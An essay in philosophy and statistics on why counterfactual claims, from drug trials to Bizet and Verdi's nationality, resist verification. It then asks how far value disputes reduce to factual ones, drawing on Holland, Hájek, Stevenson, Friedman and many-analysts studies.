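We can check forecasts for 2050 in 2050, but waiting doesn't help with claims about what would have happened. Suppose a man with pneumonia takes a new drug and recovers, and his doctor says that the drug saved him, meaning that he would have died without it. Because he took it, nobody saw what would have happened otherwise, and no later event will show whether the doctor is right.

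### One patient, two outcomes

Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, called this the fundamental problem of causal inference. In his model, which he credited to his fellow statistician Donald Rubin, every person u has two potential outcomes. Yt(u) is what happens if u gets the treatment, and Yc(u) is what happens if u gets the alternative. The effect of the treatment on that person is

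Yt(u) − Yc(u).

An observer can see only one of these values, because u gets either the treatment or the alternative. *Problem of causal inference* gives the example of Joyce, who has the standard treatment and lives another four years. With a new kind of surgery, she would have died after one. The standard treatment gave her three extra years, but neither she nor her doctors will ever know it.

Holland stressed that the effect is impossible to observe, but people can still know something about it. If you flick a switch and the light comes on, you are confident that it would have stayed off if you had left the switch alone, because you in effect assume that the room would have stayed as it was a moment ago. You would be less sure if the light had been flickering all evening. Holland called relying on such an assumption the scientific solution. Nobody can test the assumption directly, but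 careful work can make it convincing.

The same approach works for some illnesses. A woman with migraines can take a drug in alternate months and compare the months, provided the drug wears off and her migraines aren't changing for some other reason. But nobody can have the same attack of pneumonia twice, so researchers use what Holland called the statistical solution, which estimates the average effect on many people instead of the effect on one.

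### What a trial leaves open

Suppose researchers toss a coin for each of 10,000 patients to decide who gets a drug. Of those who get it, 60% recover, compared with 40% of those who don't. The coin tosses make the two groups alike on average, so 60% is an estimate of the share of all the patients who would have recovered if everyone had taken the drug, and 40% is an estimate of the share if nobody had. The estimated average effect is therefore 20 percentage points.

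It is tempting to conclude that the drug helps one patient in five and does nothing for the rest. But there are four types of patient, and the trial doesn't show how common each type is. Let a be the share who would recover either way, b the share who would recover only if treated, h the share who would recover only if untreated, and n the share who wouldn't recover either way. The drug helps the patients in b and harms those in h. The trial gives

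a + b = 0.6

a + h = 0.4

and the four shares must add up to 1. That makes three equations with four unknowns, so one share stays free. In terms of h, the others are

a = 0.4 − h, b = 0.2 + h, n = 0.4 − h.

No share can be negative, so h can't be below 0 or above 0.4. Every value in between fits the trial perfectly, including these three:

| Type of patient | If the drug harms nobody | If the two outcomes are unrelated | If the drug harms as many as possible |
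|---|---|---|---|
| **Recovers either way** | 40% | 24% | 0% |
| **Recovers only if treated** | 20% | 36% | 60% |
| **Recovers only if untreated** | 0% | 16% | 40% |
| **Doesn't recover either way** | 40% | 24% | 0% |

A trial of ten million patients would estimate the 60% and the 40% more precisely, but it wouldn't favour any of the columns, because all three predict the same two figures. *Quantifying Individual Risk for Binary Outcomes* (2024) gives the general rule. If μ1 is the recovery rate with treatment and μ0 the rate without it, then

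max(μ0 − μ1, 0) ≤ h ≤ min(μ0, 1 − μ1).

Statisticians call these Fréchet–Hoeffding bounds, and randomisation can't narrow them, because it gives no information about how the two outcomes are related in the same person.

In the left-hand column, the drug saves a fifth of the patients without harming the others. In the right-hand column, it saves three-fifths and kills two-fifths. Someone who thinks it is worse to kill a patient than to fail to save one might approve the drug in the first case and ban it in the second, but she can't tell from the trial which case she is in.

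The trial is even less useful to a bereaved family. Suppose a man took the drug and died, and his family ask whether he would have lived without it. The 40% of treated patients who die are those in h and n, so the chance that he would have lived is h/0.4, which could be anything from 0% to 100%.

Researchers can narrow the range by learning more about the patients. Suppose half of them carry a certain gene. Carriers recover 90% of the time with the drug and 10% without it, while the others recover 30% of the time with it and 70% without it. The overall recovery rates are still 60% with the drug and 40% without it. But applying the rule to each group separately shows that the drug harms between 0% and 10% of carriers and between 40% and 70% of the others, which works out to between 20% and 40% of all patients. That range is still 20 points wide, but it shows that the drug harms at least one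 patient in five, which can't be inferred from the overall averages.

Otherwise, researchers have to assume something about how a person's outcomes under different treatments are related. *Partial Identification of Distributional Parameters in Triangular Systems* (2014) describes a popular assumption, that nobody does worse with the treatment than without it, which makes h zero by definition. A trial can refute this assumption, as the figures for patients without the gene do, but no trial can confirm it. *Identification and Bounding of Joint Expectation over Potential Outcomes* (2026) considers a related assumption, that anyone who would do better than another person under one treatment would do at least as well as that person under the other. This is plausible when the treatments are two doses of the same drug, but much less so when one is surgery and the other is rest, since a frail patient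 may do well with rest but die in surgery.

Knowledge of how a drug works can make such assumptions more or less credible. If the drug kills by causing an allergic reaction, a pathologist may find signs of it. But two doctors can accept every result of the trial and disagree completely about how many people the drug harms. If neither has evidence of that kind, the one who is wrong won't find out.

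### Whether there is always a fact about what would have happened

All this assumes that every patient really is one of the four types. A witness could have seen what Tiro ate, but no one could have seen the treated man go without the drug, because that never happened.

The composer Georges Bizet was French and the composer Giuseppe Verdi was Italian. If they had been compatriots, would Bizet have been Italian, or would Verdi have been French? The American philosopher W. V. Quine wondered, in a passage that the philosopher Rieger quotes, whether any coherent theory could decide between such claims. It is hard to believe that there is any fact to find here, since somebody who knew everything about both men would be no closer to an answer.

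Most philosophers now analyse counterfactuals using possible worlds, which are complete ways things might have been. Roughly, "if A had happened, C would have happened" is true if C happens in the world most like ours in which A happens. This works well for a dropped glass, because the world most like ours in which you drop it has the same gravity and the same stone floor, so it breaks. It works less well for the claim that if Bizet and Verdi had been compatriots, both would have been Italian. *What If Bizet and Verdi had Been Compatriots?* points out that there seems to be no good reason to think the world where both are Italian is closer to ours than the one where both are French, or the reverse.

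David Lewis and the American philosopher Robert Stalnaker disagreed about such cases. For Lewis, a counterfactual is true only if its consequent holds in all the closest worlds. Bizet is Italian in only one of the two, so "Bizet would have been Italian" and "Bizet would not have been Italian" are both false. It is true only that he might have been Italian and might not have been. Stalnaker thought the analysis should pick a single world, and that where several are equally good candidates, the claim is true only if it holds whichever one we pick. "Bizet would have been Italian" holds on one choice and fails on the other, so it is neither true nor false.

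Williamson (1988), in *Bivalence and subjunctive conditionals*, sided with Lewis. He distinguished denying that Bizet would have been Italian from asserting that Bizet would have been something else. Given this distinction, a person can reject both "would" claims and still hold that every statement is either true or false.

Lewis's treatment has a counterpart in Mackie's view that both sides of a moral dispute are wrong, and Stalnaker's in Gamester's view that some moral disputes have no determinate answer. People often treat such verdicts as special to morality, but either could apply to ordinary claims about two composers. If Stalnaker is right, the premise that every factual claim has a correct answer fails for these claims. If Lewis is right, the premise holds only technically, because both claims are false, and knowing that doesn't help anyone who wants to know what nationality Bizet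 would have had.

### Tossed and untossed coins

Chance creates a problem similar to the tie between Bizet and Verdi, and chance may be everywhere, even if such ties seem rare. Hájek, in *Most Counterfactuals are False*, quotes two stories from Stalnaker. In the first, Tweedledee and Tweedledum toss a fair coin, and somebody runs off with it before they can see how it landed. Tweedledee is sure it was heads, and Tweedledum is sure it was tails. Neither has any evidence, but one of them is right. In the second, the thief takes the coin before they toss it, and they argue about how it would have landed. Stalnaker thought that neither is right in this case unless some further fact settles the question.

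Alan Hájek, a philosopher at the Australian National University, goes further and holds that both are wrong. If the toss is really a matter of chance, nothing determines how it would have come out, so anyone who says that it would have been heads has misunderstood what chance is. He thinks this applies however biased the coin is. Imagine one with a chance of only one in a million of landing tails. Someone may insist that if you tossed it, it would land heads. Hájek's reply runs as follows:

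1. Suppose that whatever is very likely to happen would happen.
2. Then if you tossed the coin 100 million times, the first toss would land heads, and so would the second, and so on for every toss.
3. If each toss would land heads, they would all land heads.
4. But the chance of 100 million heads in a row is 0.999999 to the power of 100 million, or about 4 in 10⁴⁴.
5. So it is overwhelmingly likely that at least one toss would land tails, and by the original supposition, at least one would.
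6. The tosses therefore would all land heads and would not all land heads, which is a contradiction.

Hájek rejects the opening supposition. He then argues that quantum mechanics seems to bring chance into nearly everything. If you jump, there is a tiny chance that you won't come down, so "if I jumped, I would come down" is false. The blog post *Most Counterfactuals are False* (2007) summarises his shorter argument for the same conclusion. If there is any chance that you wouldn't come down, then you might not come down, and it is inconsistent to say that you would come down but might not.

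One could resist the argument by rejecting the step from "each" to "all". A careful author can believe every sentence in her book and still believe that it contains a mistake somewhere, and perhaps a "would" claim can likewise be true despite small exceptions. Hájek finds the step too plausible to give up. He accepts that most of the counterfactuals people utter are therefore false, but allows that many are still appropriate to assert. In *Similarity accounts of counterfactuals*, he also argues that both "most" and "similar" cause structural problems for the possible-worlds analysis itself.

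Stefánsson (2017), in *Counterfactual Skepticism and Multidimensional Semantics*, tries to save ordinary counterfactuals by supposing that there are basic facts about what would have happened. He calls these facts "counterfacts" and accepts that they are unobservable. On his view, it can be true that an untossed coin would have landed heads, even if this doesn't follow from anything about the coin, the thumb or the laws of physics. Hájek replies in *Contra counterfactism*, where he grants that the view has some virtues but rejects it.

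Stefánsson's counterfacts, like Enoch's moral truths, would make some claims true but could not be observed. So if a coin is never tossed, either there is no correct answer to whether it would have landed heads or tails, or there is one that nobody could ever check. On the common view, this choice arises only for value judgments.

Tweedledee can make a weaker, testable claim about the chance of heads. Even Hájek allows that the situation may determine what that chance would have been, and anyone who doubts that it was one-half can toss similar coins a few thousand times. Similarly, doctors can say that the man would have had a 60% chance of dying without the drug, rather than that he would have died.

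But the question about harm remains unanswered if recovery is a matter of chance. Patients then don't divide into the four types, and h has no true value. A doctor could ask instead how many patients have a lower chance of recovery with the drug than without it, but the trial's recovery rates of 60% with the drug and 40% without it are consistent with any answer from nobody to just under 80%. For example, the drug might turn certain death into certain recovery for 21% of patients while lowering everyone else's chance of recovery from about 51% to about 49%.

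### Many teams, one set of data

A good randomised trial settles the average effect within its margin of error. But researchers can't randomly assign immigration to countries or skin colour to footballers, so they have to work with existing records. Several large studies have tested whether different researchers draw the same conclusions from the same records.

In *Many Analysts, One Data Set* (Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues, 2018), 29 teams with 61 analysts used the same data to test whether football referees are more likely to give red cards to players with dark skin than to those with light skin. The data covered 2,053 players from the top divisions of four European countries and every referee they had met in their careers. The teams reported their results as odds ratios, where 1 means no difference between players with the darkest and lightest skin, and 2 means that those with the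 darkest skin have twice the odds of a red card. The estimates ran from 0.89 to 2.93, with a median of 1.31. Twenty teams found a statistically significant effect and nine didn't. Neither the analysts' expertise nor their prior beliefs readily explained the differences.

The main criticism is that the teams weren't all answering the same question. As the epidemiological study *Marital status and risk of cardiovascular disease* recounts, sociologists who reanalysed the data identified four interpretations of the question. Some teams compared how often dark and light players were sent off, while others tried to isolate discrimination by adjusting for factors such as a player's position. The sociologists chose the discrimination interpretation and ran 486 versions of the analysis. The median, 1.28, was nearly the same as before, but the standard deviation fell from 0.45 to 0.06.

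Much of the disagreement may therefore have come from vague wording, which also makes some forecasts impossible to score. But the sociologists warned that their consistent answer could still be wrong. The records didn't show how many minutes each player had spent on the pitch, and an omission like that could account for the whole effect. All 486 analyses left out playing time, so they could all be wrong for the same reason, like the engineers who used the same misprinted table.

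The claim that a referee discriminated against a player is counterfactual. It means that the referee wouldn't have sent the player off for the same foul if the player's skin had been lighter. Holland's model excludes this claim, because he counted something as a cause only if each person could have been exposed to it or not, and he gave race as an example of something that doesn't qualify. Researchers could get closer by showing referees videos of the same foul with the player's skin digitally lightened or darkened, because they can assign which video each referee sees. They would then learn how referees respond to the videos on average, but not whether a particular referee wronged a particular player in 2013.

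In *Variability in the analysis of a single neuroimaging dataset by many teams*, Botvinik-Nezer, Holzmeister and colleagues (2020) gave 70 teams the brain scans of 108 people who had made decisions involving risk. Each team answered nine questions about whether activity in a given brain region was related to a given feature of the task. No two teams processed the scans in the same way, and they disagreed substantially about most of the questions.

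*Go Figure* objects that people usually cite this study for the teams' disagreement and overlook how much they agreed. To answer yes or no, a team had to choose a threshold and ignore everything below it. With a threshold of 3.1, two teams that get 3.0 and 3.2 for the same region give opposite answers despite nearly identical results. Before applying thresholds, a large group of the teams had produced strongly correlated maps. On this reading, the scans constrained the teams' results fairly well, and forcing those results into a yes or a no created much of the apparent conflict.

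In *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis*, Breznau, Rinke and colleagues (2022) asked 73 teams to test whether immigration reduces public support for social policies such as pensions and health care, using surveys from 31 countries. They promised co-authorship to every researcher who finished, whatever the result, so nobody gained by finding something striking. The teams produced 1,253 usable statistical models. Just over half showed no significant effect, a quarter showed immigration lowering support, and about 17% showed it raising support. Some teams drew separate conclusions for two measures of immigration, which made 89 conclusions in all. Teams rejected the hypothesis in 54 of these, supported it in 23 and called it untestable with the data in 12.

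The researchers listed 107 choices that several teams had made, such as which countries to include, and tried to use them to explain the spread in results. These choices, together with the teams' expertise and opinions about immigration, left about 95% of the variation in the numerical results unexplained. The teams' opinions about immigration had no significant relationship with what they found.

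According to *Toward a more credible assessment of the credibility of science*, some recent studies of this kind are too pessimistic, because they don't identify where the variation comes from, don't reproduce the incentives of ordinary research or don't combine the results properly. The point about incentives seems fair, since one of 73 teams has less reason to check its work than a team publishing alone.

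A newer project, published in *Nature*, had analysts recheck the claims of many existing papers. Most of the new analyses broadly supported the original claims, but all the analysts agreed with the original authors in only about a third of cases. In its news item *Felix Rusche contributed as an analyst to a large-scale international replication study*, the Max Planck Society reports that experienced analysts were as likely as others to get divergent results, and that experiments held up better than studies of existing records. One of the project's leaders said that the findings don't discredit earlier research but show that relying on a single analysis often hides how uncertain the answer is.

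The difference between experiments and records fits Holland's account. When a coin flip determines who gets the treatment, analysts don't have to guess what else distinguishes the two groups. Analysts who work from records do have to guess, and they can't tell from the data which guesses are right. Someone who reads a single paper on immigration and welfare sees one of the 1,253 models and can't tell what most of the others found.

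### What people would value after ideal reflection

On ideal-response theories of ethics, a claim about what is good is a counterfactual about what people would value under ideal conditions, such as full information. Those conditions never come about, so no observation can settle the claim, just as none can settle a conditional forecast whose condition is never met.

A citizen of the town with slaves can at least begin to reflect. He might spend a month listening to the slaves and then a month reading the planters' treatises on property and order, or he might do the reading first. If he hears the slaves first, the treatises may seem like excuses, but if he starts with the treatises, the slaves' complaints may seem like ingratitude. He can't try both orders, because reflection is supposed to change the person who does it, and he would start the second attempt already changed by the first.

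Suppose researchers could randomly assign 10,000 citizens to the two orders, and 60% of those who listen first end up rejecting slavery, compared with 40% of those who read first. As with the drug, the share of citizens whose final view depends on the order is b + h, or 0.2 + 2h, which lies between 20% and 100%. The experiment wouldn't show whether a particular citizen's view depended on the order.

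If a man would end up against slavery by one route and in favour of it by another, then asking what he would think after reflection is like asking whether Bizet would have been Italian if he and Verdi had been compatriots. A defender of the theory could say that one order of hearing people is ideal. But she would need a reason why the slaves should be heard before the planters, which the planters would dispute, and that reason would be a value judgment of the sort the theory was supposed to explain. Alternatively, she could count only the conclusions a person would reach by every route, much as Stalnaker counts a claim as true only if it holds whichever world we pick. This favours no one, but it gives no answer where the routes lead to different conclusions, as they might on slavery.

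A more hopeful person can answer that people often know about conditions they can't produce. Nobody has ever made a perfectly smooth surface, but Galileo worked out that a ball rolling along one would keep going, partly by considering what happens as slopes get smoother and gentler. In the same way, researchers might observe what happens as people reflect more. If the share of citizens who approve of slavery falls from 60% to 50% after a week of reflection, to 45% after two and to 42.5% after three, each fall is half the one before, and the trend points to 40%. If people who began with opposite views and heard the evidence in different orders all moved towards the same conclusion, it would be reasonable to expect more reflection to bring them closer still. Holland warned more generally against concluding that causal inference is impossible just because nobody can observe both outcomes.

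A researcher can check part of this estimate. After three weeks, she can predict what the citizens will think after ten weeks, then wait to see whether she was right. If her predictions keep failing, she has no good grounds for saying what they would think after ideal reflection. The results of partial reflection can also be evidence against a claim about ideal reflection. For example, a planter who says that anyone who understood slavery would approve of it has to explain why approval falls as his neighbours learn more about it.

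Nobody can check the step from ten weeks to the ideal. Galileo had independent reasons to think that only friction stopped the ball, and so that with less friction it would roll farther. There is no comparable theory of how ignorance and haste affect people's values. Approval of slavery might level off at 40% for a year and then collapse when citizens began to imagine being sold themselves, or it might recover as they grew used to what they had heard. The figures for the first three weeks fit either outcome. The citizens also share a language, a church and a lifelong habit of giving orders to slaves. This shared background might lead them all toward the same conclusion, and no amount of reflection among themselves would remove its influence.

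The estimate is therefore most credible where people from different places, reflecting in different ways, already have similar views and are moving closer together. On a question where their views are moving apart, such as how much equality to give up for more liberty, the same method may give each group a different limit. The average of those limits wouldn't be what any of the groups would value.

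## How far value disputes come down to disputes about facts

When two groups' values seem to be moving apart, their disagreement may be partly about facts. In the town with slaves, evidence of the slaves' misery won't refute a citizen who says the slaves' needs don't count, but it might change the mind of one who thinks they are content. If most mistaken value judgments rest on factual mistakes like the second citizen's, ordinary investigation could expose most of them.

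### Disagreement in belief and in attitude

In *Facts and Values*, the American philosopher Charles Stevenson (1963) distinguished disagreement in belief from disagreement in attitude. People disagree in belief when their beliefs can't all be true and they aren't content to leave one another's beliefs unchallenged, as when doctors argue about the cause of an illness. They disagree in attitude when one favours something more than the other does and they aren't content to leave it at that. Two friends who want to dine together but prefer different restaurants disagree in attitude, even if they hold the same beliefs about both menus.

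An argument about people's attitudes can still be a disagreement in belief. If one man thinks most voters will favour a new tax and another thinks most won't, the two men disagree about the voters, though both may hate the tax. Ideal-response theories treat moral disputes in much the same way, as disputes about what people would approve of. Stevenson thought such accounts miss what usually makes an argument a moral one.

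In Stevenson's main example, a union says that a company's workers ought to earn more, and the company says they ought not to. They may disagree in belief about the cost of living or the company's profits, but they also disagree in attitude about higher wages. He held that the attitudes determine which facts are relevant. If the company points out that wages were far lower fifty years ago, the union will call this irrelevant, because it is unlikely to change anyone's attitude to wages now. The attitudes also determine when the argument ends. If the company comes to favor higher wages, the union will stop arguing about the cost of living, even if the company still rejects its figures. If they agree on every figure and still disagree about pay, neither will think the matter settled.

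Stevenson's account of relevance seems too broad. Suppose the company's negotiator would be more willing to raise pay if he learned that the union's negotiator went to his old school. That fact would then count as relevant, although it is no reason to pay anyone more. Stevenson explains which facts influence people, but detecting mistakes also requires knowing which facts should influence them.

Ayer claimed that people never really dispute about questions of value. When someone disagrees with us about whether an action was wrong, we try to show that he has misjudged the agent's motive or the action's effects, or has overlooked some special circumstance. We hope that he will share our attitude once he accepts the facts. Ayer thought he usually does, because most people we argue with had the same moral education. If his moral education was different and he still disagrees, we say that his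 moral sense is distorted, and in the end we resort to abuse. Ayer challenged doubters to invent even one argument about value that doesn't reduce to an argument about logic or facts.

Ayer's claim is about what people can argue about, so it doesn't imply that they will end up agreeing. It also depends on a shared moral education, which makes it less reassuring than it sounds. If two slaveholders disagree about whether a slave deserved a whipping for stealing a ham, they can settle the matter by finding out whether he stole it. Their dispute comes down to facts because neither questions whether anyone may whip a slave.

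Stevenson was more cautious. He argued that science can settle every value dispute only if people who agree in all their beliefs always come to agree in attitude, and if science can produce that agreement in belief. He recommended this as a working assumption because it encourages people to look for unnoticed differences in belief, but he saw no evidence that it was true. He thought two people might know the whole scientific truth and still disagree because of their temperament, early training or social position, though he declined to say how likely this was. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Charles Leslie Stevenson*, Yale apparently denied him tenure because he had concluded that reason might be unable to resolve some ethical disputes, which was unwelcome during the Second World War.

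### Friedman's claim about policy

In *The Methodology of Positive Economics* (1953), the American economist Milton Friedman judged that disinterested citizens of Western countries disagree about economic policy mainly because they predict different consequences. He thought differences in basic values, about which people "can ultimately only fight", mattered much less.

Friedman's example was the minimum wage. Nearly everyone, he said, wants all workers to earn a living wage. Supporters of a legal minimum predict that it will reduce poverty by raising low pay. Opponents predict that it will increase poverty, because employers will hire fewer people and the lost jobs will outweigh the gain to those who stay employed. Friedman thought better economics could bring the two groups much closer together, though they might still disagree about the law's political or social effects. He said the same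 of disputes about tariffs, trade unions and price controls.

Friedman recognised that his claim was itself a factual one, but he didn't test it in the essay. The claim is also limited to "disinterested" people, which excludes many of those who argue about wages. A restaurant owner and a dishwasher may make the same prediction about a minimum wage and want different laws because one would pay it and the other would receive it.

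Even if Friedman was right, a value dispute that comes down to facts is only as easy to settle as those facts are, and the opponents may never discover who is mistaken. In 1992 New Jersey raised its minimum wage from $4.25 to $5.05 an hour, while neighbouring Pennsylvania left its own unchanged. The economists David Card and Alan Krueger surveyed 410 fast-food restaurants in the two states before and after the change and found no sign that the rise had reduced employment. David Neumark and William Wascher later studied the same event using payroll records and concluded that the rise had reduced employment. Both pairs had to estimate what would have happened in New Jersey without the rise, and many-analysts studies show how widely researchers can differ on such counterfactual questions. Friedman himself wrote that because economists can seldom run decisive experiments, they are slow to reject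 unsuccessful hypotheses, and the rejected ones keep coming back.

### Three people and one policy

A simple model separates the part of a dispute that depends on facts from the part that doesn't. Suppose a policy would save some number of lives at a cost of 100 units. A person supports the policy if

weight × lives saved > 100,

where the weight is how many units of cost she thinks it is worth paying to save one life. Ann has a weight of 3 and expects the policy to save 50 lives, which makes 150, so she supports it. Ben has a weight of 4 but expects only 20 lives, which makes 80, so he opposes it. Cal expects 50 lives, as Ann does, but his weight is 1. That makes 50, and he opposes it too.

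If all three accept that the policy would save 50 lives, Ben's total rises to 200 and he changes sides. Cal's total stays at 50, so he still opposes the policy. His opposition is a residual value disagreement, one that remains when everyone accepts the same relevant facts.

Ben and Cal vote the same way, so nobody can tell from their votes that Ben needs better evidence and Cal doesn't. If Ann assumes that everyone who opposes the policy cares less about saving lives than she does, she is right about Cal but wrong about Ben, who cares more than she does.

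The table shows what each of them would think if they all accepted the same number of lives saved.

| Lives saved | Ann (weight 3) | Ben (weight 4) | Cal (weight 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **20** | Opposes (60) | Opposes (80) | Opposes (20) |
| **30** | Opposes (90) | Supports (120) | Opposes (30) |
| **50** | Supports (150) | Supports (200) | Opposes (50) |
| **120** | Supports (360) | Supports (480) | Supports (120) |

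At 20 lives or at 120, they all agree about the policy, although Ben still gives a life four times as much weight as Cal does. People can therefore agree on every policy they have ever voted on despite having different values, and discover the difference only when a closer case comes up. At 30 lives, learning the truth corrects a factual mistake that Ann and Ben each made, and both change sides, so they still disagree with each other.

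Factual claims that everyone accepts may also be wrong. Suppose Ann, Ben and Cal all get the figure of 50 from the same report, in which a clerk mistakenly wrote 50 instead of 20. Ann and Cal will think they disagree only about values. If someone finds the clerk's mistake, Ann will change sides and their dispute will end. So before people conclude that a dispute is purely about values, they need to know that the factual claims they agree on are true.

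### Asking people to suppose something else

In real disputes nobody knows how much weight each person gives to each value, but researchers can ask people what they would think if the facts were different. The psychologist Cecilia Wainryb did this in a 1991 study of school pupils and university students. She asked them to judge acts such as a father spanking his son under different assumptions about the facts. People who accepted spanking tended to think that it taught children to behave. When told to assume that it didn't, many judged it wrong. This suggests that people who disagree about spanking often share the value judgment that it is wrong to hurt a child when it does no good.

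Wainryb's results support Ayer's description of moral argument, but they come from questions on which most people already shared the relevant value. The death penalty is a harder case for that description. In *Public Opinion and Capital Punishment*, Ellsworth and Ross (1983) surveyed 500 residents of Northern California, with a response rate of 96%, and found that 58.8% supported the death penalty. Most of these supporters said they would still support it if it turned out to deter murderers no better than life imprisonment.

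In a 1991 Gallup poll, 76% of Americans favoured the death penalty. When Gallup asked these supporters to suppose that new evidence showed it didn't lower the murder rate, support fell to 52% of Americans. About a third of the supporters therefore changed their position when asked to assume a different fact, while the rest still favoured the death penalty.

Those two-thirds may still have disagreed with the abolitionists about other facts, rather than about values. A person who stops believing in deterrence may still think that the death penalty costs less than prison, or that courts almost never convict innocent people. To isolate any disagreement about values, the pollster would have to ask each supporter about every fact that mattered to them. Many of them, however, seemed to want retribution. According to the University of Michigan's *Professor traces public support for the death penalty*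 (1995), support rose from 47% in 1966 to nearly three-quarters while belief in deterrence was falling, and retribution was by far the most common reason people gave. The belief that murderers deserve to die can be applied correctly only if courts identify the murderers correctly, but it doesn't depend on whether executions reduce the murder rate.

People's answers to "suppose" questions are also predictions about how they would react. A man who tells Gallup that he would change his mind may not believe the evidence when it arrives. Another may insist that nothing could change his mind because he doesn't expect to see such evidence.

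### Correcting people's beliefs

Researchers can avoid this problem by changing what people believe and then seeing whether their opinions change. During the 2017 French presidential campaign, the economists Oscar Barrera, Sergei Guriev, Emeric Henry and Ekaterina Zhuravskaya ran an online experiment with 2,480 voters. Some read misleading claims that Marine Le Pen, the far-right candidate, had made about refugees, some read official figures, and some read both. The misleading claims made voters more likely to support her. The official figures improved voters' knowledge of the facts but didn't reduce their support for her, even when voters read them alongside the claims they corrected.

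The political scientist Brendan Nyhan and his colleagues found something similar in the United States. In 2016 they showed people a fact-check of a speech in which Donald Trump had suggested that crime was rising. Readers, including Trump's supporters, came to hold more accurate beliefs about crime, but their opinion of him barely changed.

These experiments are weaker evidence against Friedman than they seem. A voter chooses a candidate for many reasons, and correcting one belief leaves the other reasons in place. The French researchers suggested that the official figures also reminded voters of immigration, an issue that helped Le Pen, and that this cancelled any harm to her. A correction can also be too small to matter. If Ann learns that the policy would save 40 lives instead of 50, her total falls from 150 to 120 and she still supports it. A researcher might conclude that Ann doesn't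 care about the number of lives, even though her support depends only on that number.

People are more likely to change their opinion of a policy when they learn a fact about the policy itself. In 2001 the American political scientist Martin Gilens reported that people who learned how little of the federal budget went to foreign aid were less likely to want to cut it. Many of them had apparently objected to foreign aid because they thought the programme was much larger than it was.

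### Disagreements that remain

To identify a value disagreement that doesn't come from a disagreement about facts, someone has to look for a factual explanation and fail to find one. The American philosopher Richard Brandt tried this in *Hopi Ethics* (1954), after spending time with the Hopi of Arizona. He learned that Hopi children sometimes caught birds, tied them to strings and played with them so roughly that the birds seldom lived long. One informant told him that nobody objected. Brandt thought that most white Americans would object, so he looked for a difference in belief that could explain the different reactions. He considered whether the Hopi thought that birds felt no pain, or that animals were rewarded after death for their suffering, but he found neither belief. The Hopi he talked to knew that the birds suffered, and seemed to think of animals as closer to people than white Americans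 did. Brandt concluded that the two groups probably had different basic attitudes to the suffering of animals.

Brandt was careful, and few people had tried to answer this question by interviewing people, but he worked alone with a limited number of informants and could easily have missed something. Later critics, including the American philosopher Michele Moody-Adams, doubted that an outsider could show that two cultures understood an act in the same way. The contrast with white Americans may also have been less sharp than Brandt thought, since many of them hunted birds for fun.

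The philosophers John Doris and Alexandra Plakias returned to the question in 2008 with evidence from psychology. One of their cases came from Dov Cohen and Richard Nisbett, who had sent employers across the United States letters from an invented job applicant. In some letters he admitted killing a man who had boasted of sleeping with his fiancée and then challenged him to a fight. Employers in the South and West replied more helpfully than employers in the North. When he admitted stealing cars instead, there was no such difference. The southern and western employers seem to have judged this particular killing less harshly, rather than being kinder to criminals in general.

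A defender of the factual explanation can say that people in the South expect a man who ignores an insult to suffer more of them. Nisbett and Cohen traced the southern attitude toward insults to a time when herders had to look dangerous because thieves could easily drive off their animals. If they are right, the facts of herding help explain its origin. But an employer in Georgia today who has no animals to lose may still hold the attitude, and pointing out that he has no herd to protect won't change his mind.

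Doris and Plakias also described an unpublished study in which American and Chinese students read the same story about a murder committed by a member of an ethnic minority. Unless the authorities punish somebody soon, a mob will riot and kill many members of that minority. The authorities can prevent this by framing an innocent man. The American students were more inclined to condemn framing him, while the Chinese students were more inclined to hold the potential rioters responsible. This is better evidence of a value disagreement than Brandt's, because the researchers wrote the main facts into the story. But readers don't always believe the facts they are given. A student who doubts that the riot would happen, or who expects the truth about the innocent man to come out, is judging a different case from the one described.

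These doubts can't be removed entirely. In 1970 the Indian economist Amartya Sen called a value judgment basic for a person if she would keep it whatever the facts were. He pointed out that people can show a judgment isn't basic by finding a fact that would make her give it up, but they can't prove that it is, because there may always be a fact they haven't tried. So if people still disagree after checking every fact they have thought of, the remaining disagreement may be about values, or they may have overlooked a relevant fact. Stevenson would see this as a reason to keep looking.

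### Values that influence beliefs

Ann, Ben and Cal estimate the lives saved without regard to whether they like the policy, but real people may let their preferences influence their estimates. Friedman wrote that experts and laymen alike are tempted to shape their factual conclusions to fit what they already want. Stevenson knew this too, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates his view with drinkers who want one more beer and so convince themselves that the pub closes late. The drinkers will discover their mistake at closing time, but if Ben expects few lives saved because he dislikes the government that proposed the policy, he may never discover his. Even if somebody corrects his estimate, he may look for another objection.

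The American legal scholar Dan Kahan and his colleagues tested how much politics affects people's reading of evidence. They gave 1,111 Americans invented figures from a trial of a skin cream. In one version, 223 of the 298 patients who used the cream got better, compared with 107 of the 128 who didn't use it. The cream appeared to do harm, since only 75% of those who used it got better, against 84% of those who didn't, but someone who compared only 223 with 107 would conclude that it worked. Other participants saw the same numbers presented as the results of a ban on carrying concealed handguns. They were more likely to get the right answer if it suited their politics. The gap between liberals and conservatives was widest among those who were best with numbers, which Kahan and his colleagues took to mean that people use their skill selectively, to avoid conclusions they dislike.

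The claim about skill hasn't held up well. Emil Persson and colleagues repeated the experiment with a preregistered plan and reported in 2021 that they found little support for it. In 2023 Michael Stagnaro, Ben Tappin and David Rand found no association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning in a large probability sample of Americans. The broader finding that people judge evidence more favourably when it suits their side has more support, but their values may not be the cause. Someone who has read ten studies showing that gun bans work has a reason to suspect a mistake in an eleventh that shows the opposite. That justification is weaker in Kahan's experiment, because participants had to say what the numbers showed, not whether they believed them.

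If values affect beliefs in this way, a dispute that looks like Ben's may be partly like Cal's, because the facts people argue about are not what divides them. But this influence doesn't make the facts harder to check. Someone who misreads the figures because of his politics has still made an arithmetic mistake that anyone with the same numbers can find.

### How much evidence is enough

The American philosopher Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that values affect factual judgments even when nobody is biased. Evidence never makes a scientific hypothesis certain, so a scientist who accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough. Rudner held that how strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. She should want much stronger evidence before accepting that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of a poison than before accepting that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

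A short calculation shows how this works. Let p be the probability that the hypothesis is true. Accepting it if it is false costs A, and rejecting it if it is true costs R. It is better to accept the hypothesis when

(1 − p)A < pR, which means when p > A/(A + R).

If wrongly accepting a batch of buckles is 4 times as bad as wrongly rejecting it, an inspector should accept the batch when she is more than 80% sure that it is good. If wrongly accepting a drug is 999 times as bad as wrongly rejecting it, she should want to be more than 99.9% sure.

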